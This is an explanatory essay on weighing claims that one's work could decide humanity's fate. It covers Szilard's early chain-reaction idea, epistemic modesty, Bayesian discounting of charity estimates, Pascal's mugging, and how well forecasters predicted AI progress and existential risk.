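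Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, left Berlin soon after Hitler took power. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled saying in 1932 that if he wanted to help save mankind, he would probably go into nuclear physics, where he had not yet worked. In September 1933 he read that Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, had dismissed the industrial use of atomic energy as "moonshine". Soon afterwards, while crossing a street in London, he realized that an element that absorbed one neutron and emitted two could sustain a chain reaction. He already knew from an H. G. Wells novel what atomic bombs might do to the world's cities.

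He did not know of any such element. He suspected beryllium, but only because the published mass of helium was wrong. He applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. When he tried to interest other physicists, Patrick Blackett told him he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England.

A critic in 1934 could have applied the discounting argument to Leo Szilard. The critic would have reasoned that hardly anyone ever matters this much and that Szilard had no results, so he was probably not important. The critic would also have concluded that atomic bombs were probably nothing to worry about, eleven years before two of them destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

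This is a good counterexample to the last step, but it is less clear that the critic would have been wrong about Szilard. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace asked Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, how reasonable Szilard had been. Wellerstein answered that the patent relied on a nuclear phenomenon that nobody in 1934 knew to exist. He said Szilard had imagined something closer to artificial radioactivity than to fission, and had mixed one good idea with many wrong ones. Wellerstein thought people had "perhaps accurately" taken Szilard for a kind of crank, and that there was no good reason at the time to think the idea would work.

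In December 1938, Szilard gave up and asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later, he learned that chemists in Germany had split the uranium nucleus. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, an official American history, experiments by Szilard, by Enrico Fermi and by a French team confirmed in March 1939 that uranium released about two neutrons for each one it absorbed. A few physicists now had good reason to think their next decisions could affect the outcome of a world war, though none had yet visibly changed anything. The events of 1939 therefore refute the ban on such beliefs, although Szilard's hunch of 1934 does not.

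Retellings often leave out the five years between Szilard's idea in 1933 and Fermi's response in early 1939, after the discovery of fission. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, goes straight from the idea to Fermi answering "Nuts!" and putting the chance of a chain reaction at 10 percent. This omission makes Szilard's first guess look much better supported than it was.

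It is unclear how much difference Szilard's efforts made. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarizes a study by Katja Grace, who examined his case because people had cited him as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and reduced the risk. She found that his patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention. His campaign for secrecy did delay some publications, and probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that project fell far behind for other reasons. The letter to President Roosevelt that he arranged for Einstein to sign led to a government committee, but the committee does not seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme. Wellerstein credited that acceleration to a report by British scientists.

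Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, rates Szilard's influence higher. He credits Szilard with persuading Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite could be used in a reactor. The Germans had got this measurement wrong and relied instead on heavy water, whose supply was vulnerable to attack. Ord adds that Soviet physicists published accurate figures for graphite, which the Germans apparently overlooked, so Szilard's secrecy may have been unnecessary.

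Ord also provides evidence for Shulman's point that others would take up a neglected problem when it became urgent. Only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau are known to have thought of a neutron chain reaction in the six years or so before the news of fission. Three more physicists had the idea independently within about a week of the news. Although Szilard was right very early, the world would have learned of the danger almost as soon without him.

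### Prophecies and rescue plans that failed

We can't infer much from one success about how often such claims are right. Szilard made his remark about saving mankind in a conversation with Otto Mandl, a timber merchant who said he knew how to prevent the wars that might destroy it. Mandl thought people needed danger and heroism, and that an enterprise aimed at leaving the earth would satisfy that need. People did later leave the earth, but wars continued. In 1954 a small group in the Chicago area, led by Dorothy Martin, expected a great flood on 21 December and a rescue by flying saucer. Neither came. Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast about nanotechnology is another example.

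Other cases are harder to classify. During the war, the physicist Niels Bohr proposed bringing the Soviet Union into the atomic project as a partner to prevent an arms race. Roosevelt was receptive, but Churchill blocked the plan, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that the heat of an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and burn the whole world. Further calculations by his colleagues convinced him and the others that this was impossible. Someone who had dismissed Teller's worry because nobody is ever in a position to destroy the world would have reached the right conclusion without checking whether the atmosphere could ignite.

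We can't estimate a success rate from these examples, because we remember them for what happened afterwards. Suppose 1,000 small groups claim to have found a danger to humanity, and 10 of them are right. If historians remember eight of the correct groups and 20 of the mistaken ones, 29 percent of the remembered groups will have been right, although the true rate is 1 percent. A critic who collects only doomsday cults will find a rate of zero. Ord similarly warns that his own list of influential people in the atomic project is biased towards those who turned out to have large effects.

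A list of people who did save the world would not help either. In 2010, one participant in the debate cited Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who opposed firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis, and Stanislav Petrov, who judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm in 1983. Both may have prevented a nuclear war, but neither had claimed beforehand that he would. Their cases show that individuals sometimes matter enormously, but they don't help us judge how far to believe people who say they will.

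A fair sample would have to start from the claims. Researchers could choose a period, search its pamphlets, patents and newspapers for small groups that announced a danger to humanity before they had results, and record what evidence each group had at the time. They would look up what happened only after that. They would need to score separately whether the danger was real, whether the group's reasons were good and whether its work helped, since Szilard would score differently on each.

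The research group AI Impacts has done some of the groundwork. Its *Examples of early action on risks* looks for cases that resemble AI risk in three respects: the danger was new, eminent scientists were not very concerned, and the prediction was complicated. The group's *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) covers 20 possible attempts to deal with a problem a decade or more ahead, and rates six as worth further study, including early work against antibiotic resistance and preparations for geomagnetic storms. None was clearly as prescient as Szilard's. The survey can show that such foresight is hard to find, but it can't be used to calculate a success rate, because AI Impacts looked for prescient actions and not for everyone who had sounded an alarm.

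Even if researchers found a fair sample of 20 groups and all of them had been wrong, the true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 groups without a single success. History could therefore justify considerable scepticism about an unproven group, but it could hardly justify the lowest estimates from 2010.

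Some outcomes would also be hard to score, since a danger that somebody averts can look like a false alarm. Many scientists joined the American and British atomic bomb projects because they feared Germany would get the bomb first. Germany never came close, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known this. A sample scored only by outcomes would count the scientists' fear as a mistake, but Ord still considers the race reasonable given what they knew at the time.

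### Modest epistemology and the problem of cranks

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He uses "modest epistemology" to mean the view that people should rarely trust their own reasoning over expert opinion or over the track record of people in a similar position. The book develops his 2010 remark that the world is not competent enough for such a rule.

He mainly argues that the reliability of expert opinion depends on incentives. Mispriced shares are very hard to find because anyone who notices one can make money by trading on the error until it disappears. In many other institutions, decision-makers gain little by correcting a mistake and the people who see it have no power to correct it, so an outsider can sometimes correctly judge that the institution is wrong. In his best-known example, he concluded from reading economics blogs that the Bank of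 Japan's monetary policy was far too tight and was costing the country trillions of dollars. The bank later changed its leadership and loosened its policy, and he reported that real growth rose to 2.3 percent.

The argument about incentives is sound, and it explains why silence from experts means more in some fields than in others. The example is weaker, because Yudkowsky chose it himself and an economy can grow for reasons other than a change in monetary policy. He had also sided with economists who were already criticizing the bank, so his success, if it was one, supports choosing carefully between experts more than overruling them all.

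In the same year, Gregory Lewis published the essay *In defence of epistemic modesty*. He argued that people should give their own opinion no extra weight just because it is theirs, and should generally adopt the view that a weighted survey of experts and equally competent people would support. He distinguished what a person finds convincing in their own judgment from what they should believe all things considered. On this view, a researcher could pursue and argue for an unpopular idea while admitting that it was probably wrong.

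Critics can apply Yudkowsky's test to his own alternative, under which someone who has studied a subject and can explain why the experts have bad incentives may trust their own conclusion. If this rule lets people ignore experts, it also proves too much, because it would let the inventor of a perpetual motion machine conclude that his machine works. He has studied the subject for years, and he can explain that physicists build their careers on the accepted laws of thermodynamics and that no journal would reward them for questioning those laws.

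Yudkowsky did not intend it as a licence. He advises people to make bets, run small experiments and learn from the results, and to think mostly about the subject rather than their own standing. This advice helps, but many cranks believe they already follow it. Suppose that 5 percent of the people who reject expert opinion after examining the incentives are right. Someone who knows of nothing that distinguishes them from the rest should put their own chance of being right at 5 percent. Strong conviction doesn't distinguish them, because the other 95 percent have it too. They need something rarer among cranks, such as a record of successful predictions or a result others can check.

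khafra's rejoinder therefore applies to both sides. A ban on believing that one's work is decisive would have been wrong in 1939, and a general permission to overrule experts would be wrong about perpetual motion. But if modesty only means that most people in this position are mistaken, and immodesty only means that evidence about the subject can sometimes outweigh this, the two are compatible. What remains is a disagreement about the strength of the evidence in a particular case.

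Szilard's conduct gave some indication in advance that he was a visionary rather than a crank. Wellerstein wondered whether a visionary is simply "a crank who later turns out to be correct", in which case nobody could tell the two apart beforehand. But Szilard's patent depended on a stated condition, the existence of an element that gives off more neutrons than it absorbs, and an experiment could show whether a given element met it. When the elements he had hopes for failed, he asked to withdraw the patent, which a crank would have been less likely to do.

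### Checking a use of the objection

These checks help show whether an objection like "this argument would also have dismissed Szilard" is sound.

1. Write out the argument without its subject, including how strong its conclusion is. "This can't be true" and "this is less likely than it sounds" are different conclusions.
2. Confirm that the premises were true of the comparison case when people made the claim, using only what they knew then. Szilard in 1934 fits the description of someone with a large claim and no results. Szilard in March 1939 does not, because he had made a decisive measurement.
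3. Confirm that the conclusion was false. "Atomic bombs are not a danger" was false in 1934, but "Szilard probably can't show how to make one" was true.
4. If the conclusion is only a probability, ask for a count of cases chosen by what people claimed. A single exception refutes a ban, but it is no surprise to someone who expects 1 group in 100 to be right.
5. See whether a weaker version of the argument survives, and answer that one. A defender is being evasive if they keep refuting the ban after the critic has said that they only meant a reference class. A critic is being evasive if they retreat to the reference class and keep the near certainty that only the ban would have justified.
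6. Apply the same test to the rule the objector would use instead. If that rule would also approve the perpetual motion machine, the objector has to weaken it too.

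## Deciding whether to fund the work

A donor can think a danger is probably imaginary and still pay for work on it. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the danger is real, and that if it is, a $100 million programme would lower the chance of everyone dying by one in 1,000. The expected benefit is 0.01 × 0.001 × 8 billion people, or 80,000 lives, at a cost of $1,250 each. (Figures in this section not attributed to a named person or work are invented.) Even the best health charities usually need several thousand dollars to save a life, so the low probability that the danger is real isn't enough reason to refuse.

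The high stakes also don't give the donor enough reason to accept. The one in 1,000 figure was a guess. If the programme achieves nothing, the 8 billion lives are multiplied by zero, and if it speeds up the arrival of dangerous AI, they are multiplied by a negative number. The same 8 billion lives are at stake in every other project to prevent extinction. The decision therefore depends on how much difference the money makes, which donors can usually estimate only roughly.

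### Karnofsky's adjustment

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky argued that donors should not rank charities by such estimates without asking how reliable the estimates are. He had met many people who thought that charities working against extinction must be the best, because "any imaginable probability of success" would give them the highest expected value. Someone who ignored reliability would let a child drown to save a $1,000 suit, given a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research could save two lives.

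His model for doing better was a website that ranks beers. The site effectively adds ten reviews at its average score, 3.66 out of 5, to every beer. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and one with 100 of them scores 4.88.

An estimate of a charity's value has no count of reviews, so Karnofsky used the size of its likely error instead. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation σ. The estimate is e, and its error is also normal, with standard deviation τ. At Karnofsky's request, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, derived the result:

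adjusted estimate = (m/σ² + e/τ²) / (1/σ² + 1/τ²)

This is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, in which the more precise figure gets more weight.

Charities differ so much in the good they do per dollar that it helps to measure them in powers of ten. On this scale, the typical charity is 0, one that does ten times as much good per dollar is 1, and one that does 10,000 times as much is 4. The prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about two-thirds of charities do between a tenth and ten times as much good per dollar as the typical charity. An estimate puts a new charity at 4.

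| Error of the estimate | Adjusted estimate | Median, compared with the typical charity | Mean, compared with the typical charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 6 times | 53 times |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 17 times | 107 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 1,600 times | 2,700 times |

A claim of 10,000 times shrinks to about 6 times with an error of 2, but only to about 1,600 times with an error of 0.5. These are medians, so the true value is as likely to be above them as below. The means are larger because the small chance that the charity is extremely good raises the average more than the chance that it is poor lowers it. A donor who wants to do the most good in expectation should use the means.

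This can change the choice. After the adjustment, a well-studied charity with an estimate of 2 and an error of 0.25 has a median of 76 times the typical charity and a mean of 89 times. It beats the new charity if the new one's error is 2, as Karnofsky would expect. If the new one's error is 1.5, the new charity has the higher mean, although its median is still far lower.

The spread of the prior matters too. In a comment on the post, David Barry considered charities that treat a parasitic disease, and assumed that an estimate of $100 per life saved described the top 5 percent of them. If the cost per life saved varies by a factor of 10,000 across the middle 95 percent of these charities, a typical one saves a life for about $4,500. If it varies by only a factor of 10, the figure is $260. Karnofsky admitted that he couldn't usefully state his own prior for charities. He preferred to present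 his judgment as an intuition, because a formula that left out most of what he knew could be less accurate.

### When a higher estimate counts for less

Karnofsky went further and suggested that a rough estimate's error grows with the size of its claim. Returning to an ordinary scale, with a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, suppose the estimate is X and its error is also X. The formula then gives

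adjusted estimate = X / (X² + 1)

This is 0.5 when X is 1, about 0.1 when X is 10, and 0.001 when X is 1,000. Past a certain point, a larger claim makes the charity look worse. Karnofsky found this natural. If he had calculated that mosquito nets saved a life for a hundredth of a cent, he would have suspected a mistake.

Several independent estimates can support a higher adjusted figure than one can. GiveWell's follow-up, *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, considers n equally rough estimates that all give the same value X. The adjusted figure is then nX/(X² + n), which is at most √n/2. That maximum is 0.5 for one estimate, 1 for four and 5 for 100. The follow-up warns that separate calculations are rarely independent because they tend to share data and assumptions. It favors checking a charity's account of itself from many different angles.

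Ord questioned whether the error should grow as fast as the estimate, and mentioned the square root of X as an alternative. The adjusted figure would then be X/(X + 1), which keeps rising with X but never reaches 1. Karnofsky answered that the error must grow in proportion to X if the chance that the right figure is zero or less stays the same. Proportional error may be a reasonable assumption for very rough calculations. The claim that a higher estimate can count against a charity depends on it, but the advice to discount rough estimates heavily does not.

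### Kaas's reply

MIRI paid for a detailed response, Steven Kaas's *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013). It argues that the adjustment makes work on existential risk look poor only if the prior already treats very high returns as almost impossible. In one of Karnofsky's examples, the estimate is ten standard deviations above the prior mean. A normal prior makes a value that high about 10²² times less likely than the mean, so hardly any evidence could make it believable.

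Shulman had pointed out that such a prior conflicts with history. Vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones. Someone with a normal prior could not believe, even in hindsight, that smallpox vaccination had done so much more good than an ordinary charity. They would also have to conclude that humanity has no great future, because otherwise the successful search for dangerous asteroids would have been immensely valuable.

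Karnofsky agreed that a normal prior on lives saved was unreasonable. He had used it to keep the mathematics simple. He thought a log-normal prior, which is normal on a logarithmic scale, was defensible. He expected the same broad conclusions from any reasonable prior in which the probability of doing at least X good falls faster than X rises.

Kaas tested this with a prior of that kind. In it, every charity saves at least 10 lives per million dollars, and the probability that a charity saves at least X lives per million dollars is (10/X)^1.5. One charity in 1,000 then saves at least 1,000 lives, the figure Kaas used for international aid, and one in a million saves at least 100,000, the figure he used for work on existential risk.

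The donor doesn't need to be sure that a charity will save 100,000 lives, even if the probability starts at one in a million. A 1 percent chance of saving that many is worth as much as the certainty of saving 1,000. Raising the probability from one in a million to 1 percent takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10,000. Raising the aid charity's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 99 percent takes a ratio of about 100,000. So a donor who is confident in the aid charity has already accepted stronger evidence than the other charity needs to reach 1 percent. Kaas added that most of the million charities are easy to rule out, because nobody has a plausible argument that they are extremely effective.

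Four independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, would together supply the 10,000. So would a single piece with a ratio of 10,000, and Kaas thought Karnofsky had put too much emphasis on the number of sources. He also noted that many observations of one step in an argument leave the other steps as uncertain as before.

The evidence for aid comes largely from counting what happened to people, while the evidence for work on AI consists mostly of arguments. If there is a 1 percent chance that all four arguments would seem convincing even if the work were useless, their combined likelihood ratio is at most 100. The probability then rises only to 1 in 10,000, and the work is worth a hundredth as much as aid. Kaas showed that evidence can overcome a low prior, but did not show that the available evidence is strong enough to do so.

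He also compared the two causes using published estimates. In a talk at MIRI's conference, Anna Salamon had estimated that research on AI risk saves eight present lives per dollar in expectation. Kaas assumed that aid saved about one life per $1,000, and calculated that the research would match aid even if her estimate had only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. He suspected that she had overestimated, but not by a factor of 10,000. His calculation assumes that the research is worth either the full estimate or nothing. It leaves out the possibility that the research does harm, which Kaas said separately that a donor would have to check.

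Another of his objections is that donors may count the prior twice. The person who produced an estimate may already have lowered it because it seemed too good to be true, and a donor may then lower it again for the same reason. Kaas acknowledged that when an organization estimates its own value, upward bias is the more likely problem.

Aid might also affect the distant future. One reader suggested that the prior should cover all the indirect effects of saving lives, including faster development and lower existential risk. Counting these effects would narrow the gap between the two causes. Kaas thought it would be a major coincidence if saving lives in poor countries were also the best way to keep humanity safe.

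Kaas and Karnofsky disagreed less than the title of Kaas's post suggests. Kaas accepted in the comments that Karnofsky had never claimed the adjustment rules out all work on existential risk. Karnofsky had rejected only the argument that any chance at all is enough to justify such work.

### Pascal's mugging

That argument leads to the puzzle Yudkowsky called *Pascal's Mugging*, in which a stranger asks for five dollars to save an enormous number of lives. In Bostrom's version, which *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues, the mugger offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life for his wallet. If the probability that the mugger can deliver is 10⁻²⁰, a promise of 10³⁰ lives has an expected value of 10 billion lives.

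The common reply that the mugger's claim is 99.99 percent likely to be wrong only divides the promised benefit by 10,000, and the mugger can multiply the promise by a million. With Karnofsky's formula, the offer is worth slightly less than 1/X, where X is the promised benefit, so a larger promise makes the offer worth less. Karnofsky said he would worry more about a threat to harm one person than about a threat to harm 100.

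Kaas objected that people should get their probabilities from a model of the world, rather than choose them to produce sensible decisions. Hanson's leverage penalty is an attempt at such a model. A donor could instead cap how much any outcome can matter, so that the mugger eventually can't offer anything better. This changes the donor's values and leaves the probabilities alone. Karnofsky can reasonably treat an absurd result as a sign of a mistake, but he can't tell from the result whether the mistake is in his prior or in his values.

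Yudkowsky didn't want MIRI's supporters to rely on this kind of reasoning. In *Pascal's Muggle*, he regretted that people had started using his term "Pascal's mugging" for any charitable appeal with high stakes, even when the chance of success wasn't small. He thought that people living just before the arrival of very powerful AI should expect to find many medium-sized chances to affect the future, so they would have no reason to look for tiny ones.

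Yudkowsky made the point more forcefully in a comment that begins by repeating *PASCAL'S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS* three times. A critic had claimed that a filmed talk based its argument on a 1 in 2,000 chance. Before watching the talk, Yudkowsky promised to disown it if it gave Friendly AI no more than that chance of saving the world, because he didn't take on long projects with such low odds. He wrote that there ought to be some effort against existential risk with a better chance, and that if there wasn't, somebody should start one.

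The talk turned out to use four probabilities:

- 80 percent that people eventually build advanced AI
- 80 percent that such an AI kills us if it has no safeguards
- 40 percent that we manage to build safeguards
- 30 percent that current work is the reason we manage

The probabilities multiply to just under 8 percent, which Yudkowsky gave as 7. He didn't endorse every figure, but said that people reasonably start internet companies with a 7 percent chance of a large payoff. He also said that in any large effort that either succeeds or fails, an extra dollar changes the probability of success very little. He thought the reasoning would resemble Pascal's wager only if the whole effort had a tiny chance of working and its supporters used the high stakes to end the discussion.

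The critic replied that the 30 percent would have to be the chance that we live if MIRI gets funding and die if it doesn't. Few donors could be that confident in their choice of organization. The critic was right about what a donor needs to know. Yudkowsky had called 30 percent too low because any later success would probably owe something to MIRI, but such a success could still have been possible without MIRI. If the 30 percent is replaced with 1 percent, the product falls to about 0.26 percent, or 1 in 390. Yudkowsky's comparison with starting a company then fits less well, although a 1 in 390 chance of preventing extinction would still be worth a great deal of money.

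### How small a chance is enough

In *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, Shulman put MIRI's effect on existential risk below 10 percent, but he denied that a charity of moderate size needs a chance that high to be worth funding. The world's annual output was then about $80 trillion, and he valued its total wealth, including people's skills, in the quadrillions. On those figures, a 10 percent chance of averting extinction would be worth trillions of dollars.

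He then looked at what people had paid to reduce other risks. They had spent tens of billions of dollars on nuclear and biological risks, and over $100 million on asteroids, although the chance of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs was only about 1 in 100 million per year, or about 1 in a million per century. If the $100 million removed that whole risk for a century, the price was $100 trillion per extinction averted. At the same price, a $1 million grant for AI safety would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million.

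This standard may be too generous. Governments don't always spend money well, and the asteroid search may also protect people from smaller impacts, so only part of its cost goes toward preventing extinction. The asteroid estimates are also more reliable, because astronomers can work out how often large asteroids hit the earth. A claim that a grant lowers AI risk by 1 in 100 million is a rough guess of the kind Karnofsky would discount heavily.

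*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* argues for two thresholds, one above which donors should definitely fund a project and one below which they definitely shouldn't. This suits a field with such uncertain numbers, because it leaves room for projects that need more study. But a project that passes even the higher threshold may not be the best use of the money, and Shulman put more weight on comparing it with the alternatives. After a month of talking to donors in England, he listed what they were considering instead of MIRI:

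- 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, and other groups that build up the effective altruism movement
- the charities GiveWell recommended, partly to help GiveWell grow while it and others investigated which causes were best
- the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford
- hiring people to evaluate the options
- a fund that would invest the money until better opportunities or evaluations appeared

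To argue for patience, he asked Yudkowsky whether, if it were 1960, he would rather have ten smart people work on Friendly AI until 1980, or a billion dollars, a large movement and several research teams starting in 1990. Yudkowsky wanted both. He had been willing to send some money to the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches people to reason better, until it was running, but thought the money should then go back to MIRI.

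### A choice between three options

Suppose a donor has $1 million for reducing AI risk. The donor could give it to the group with the thin technical record, give it to a better-established group that already has most of the money it can use well, or invest it for five years and then decide.

For each group, the donor estimates the chance that its work helps, the chance that it does harm, and how much difference $1 million makes in either case. The last two columns show reductions in the probability of catastrophe, in parts per 10 million, assuming the danger is real.

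| Option | Chance it helps | Chance it harms | Effect of $1 million if it helps | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 10% | 2% | 100 | 8 |
| The other group | 30% | 5% | 40 | 10 |

(Harm is as large as help, so the first expected reduction is (0.10 − 0.02) × 100.)

Waiting is harder to value. At 5 percent a year, the million grows to about $1.28 million in five years. But the donor thinks early work matters more, and that a dollar will do only 40 percent as much good by then. If the donor learns nothing while waiting, they will give the money to the other group, for an expected reduction of 10 × 1.28 × 0.4, or about 5.

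If the donor does learn which groups help, the result is better. There is a 10 percent chance that the first group helps, which is worth 100. There is a 27 percent chance that only the second group helps, which is worth 40. If neither helps, the donor keeps the money. The expected value is 20.8, or about 10.6 after the growth and the delay. If the donor has an even chance of learning this, waiting is worth about 7.9.

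The second group ranks first by a narrow margin. Waiting would be the best option if the donor were sure to learn which groups help, but it would be worthless if the decisive AI arrived before the five years were up. If news lowered the first group's chance of helping from 10 to 5 percent, its expected reduction would fall from 8 to 3.

The donor's credence in the cause doesn't affect this ranking, because it scales all three results equally. The stakes don't affect it either, because all three options aim to prevent the same catastrophe. Both matter when the donor considers leaving the cause. With a credence of 10 percent, the second group lowers the risk by 1 in 10 million, which saves an expected 800 of the 8 billion people now alive. At $4,000 per life, the same money would save 250 people through aid, so the second group does better even if the donor ignores future generations. With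 a credence of 1 percent, the group would save only 80 present lives in expectation, and the donor would have to give future generations some weight to prefer it.

All these inputs are guesses, and the three options differ by less than the likely errors, so the donor has good reason to pay for better information first. Knowing today which groups help would raise the expected reduction from 10 to 20.8. If the effect is proportional to the money given, the donor could spend just over half of the million finding this out and still do as much good with the rest.

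## Scoring earlier estimates against outcomes

A donor who wants better information before giving can start with forecasts that are old enough to check. People have been publishing estimates about AI since the dispute of 2010, and some of the events they forecast have now happened or failed to happen. (Worked examples in this section that name no source use invented figures.)

### What can be scored

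Nobody would be left to score the forecasts if AI killed everyone, and survival would give very little credit to the forecasters who called extinction unlikely. Rose Hadshar reported the AI results of a 2022 forecasting tournament in a post she wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute. AI experts gave extinction from AI by 2100 a median probability of 3 percent. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-range questions, gave it 0.38 percent. Bayes' rule compares two forecasters by the probability each gave to what actually happened, so if humanity survives to 2100, the likelihood ratio is 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03. A reader who considered the two figures equally likely to be right in 2022 would then give the lower one a 50.7 percent chance in 2100.

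The one-in-a-billion estimate of Yudkowsky's chances has the same problem. If somebody else builds the first Friendly AI, almost everyone in the 2010 thread will have expected that, whatever figure they preferred.

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to score because they concern events a few years away and people's estimates differ by large multiples. Progress is also an early step in most accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe, so a forecaster who underestimated it has probably made an early factor in the product too small, though the later factors may still be right.

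### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Over four stages, they made and explained their forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. The table gives the median forecasts for AI.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
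| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The organizers could not pay participants for being right about 2100, so on the long-range questions they rewarded those who best predicted the other participants' answers. People who did well at this tended to be less worried. Among the top fifth, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.088 percent for superforecasters and 0.24 percent for AI experts. That would favour the low estimates if people who are better at predicting their colleagues are also better at predicting the future, which nobody has shown over such long periods. Hadshar adds that the superforecasters scored higher because they predicted one another well, and that they are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

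The organizers also paid people for persuading others, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially moved the other after four months of discussion. They thought this would be puzzling if the participants were careful Bayesians, but less so if the participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. In support of the second explanation, the researchers found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong, and overestimated how worried others were.

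Some participants had a simpler explanation. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one recalled often waiting more than a week for teammates' replies and forgetting the details by then. The team was a dozen people, most with anonymous usernames. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Many participants may not have argued much, so the tournament is weaker evidence than it seems that argument can't settle the question.

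A smaller project later looked for what would change people's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some concerned about AI risk and others sceptical. The concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would move their estimates the most. This is more useful than averaging the two figures, because both sides learn in advance what they should watch for.

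Estimates can also depend heavily on how a question is worded. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. One of its employees thought the wording would affect experts and superforecasters less, but had no test showing how much less.

### How the near-term forecasts did

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to four AI results. Three are scores on the standard tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

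| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four results are not independent, because they all reflect language models improving faster than expected. Multiplying the ratios in the last column, which gives 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, therefore overstates the evidence for them. The right figure could be as low as 3 or 4 to 1.

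The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the price was $7.50. The experts' forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air was 60 times too high, and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high. The experts may expect more from technology in general, which would explain why they were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extends the current trend.

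The institute found practically no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risk. This gives neither side support for claiming to be the better judge, including critics of the low estimates who might argue that people who were wrong about progress are probably wrong about extinction too. The test is limited, because the accuracy scores cover only 38 questions and mix AI with energy, weapons and other subjects. More answers are due in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI roughly as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

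### Newer surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month. In late 2025 it asked them to predict the best score AI would reach in 2026 on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 14 percent, rising to 33 percent by the end of 2030. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant 5 problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The forecast was too low, but by less than it seems from the percentages.

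The same thing nearly happened in spring 2026. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the longest software task that a model can complete 80 percent of the time, based on how long the task takes a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April, the figure stood at 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May. In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happens. The survey's demanding definition of AGI requires AI to outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at limited cost. A forecaster who misjudges progress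 on METR's measure could still be right about when AGI will arrive.

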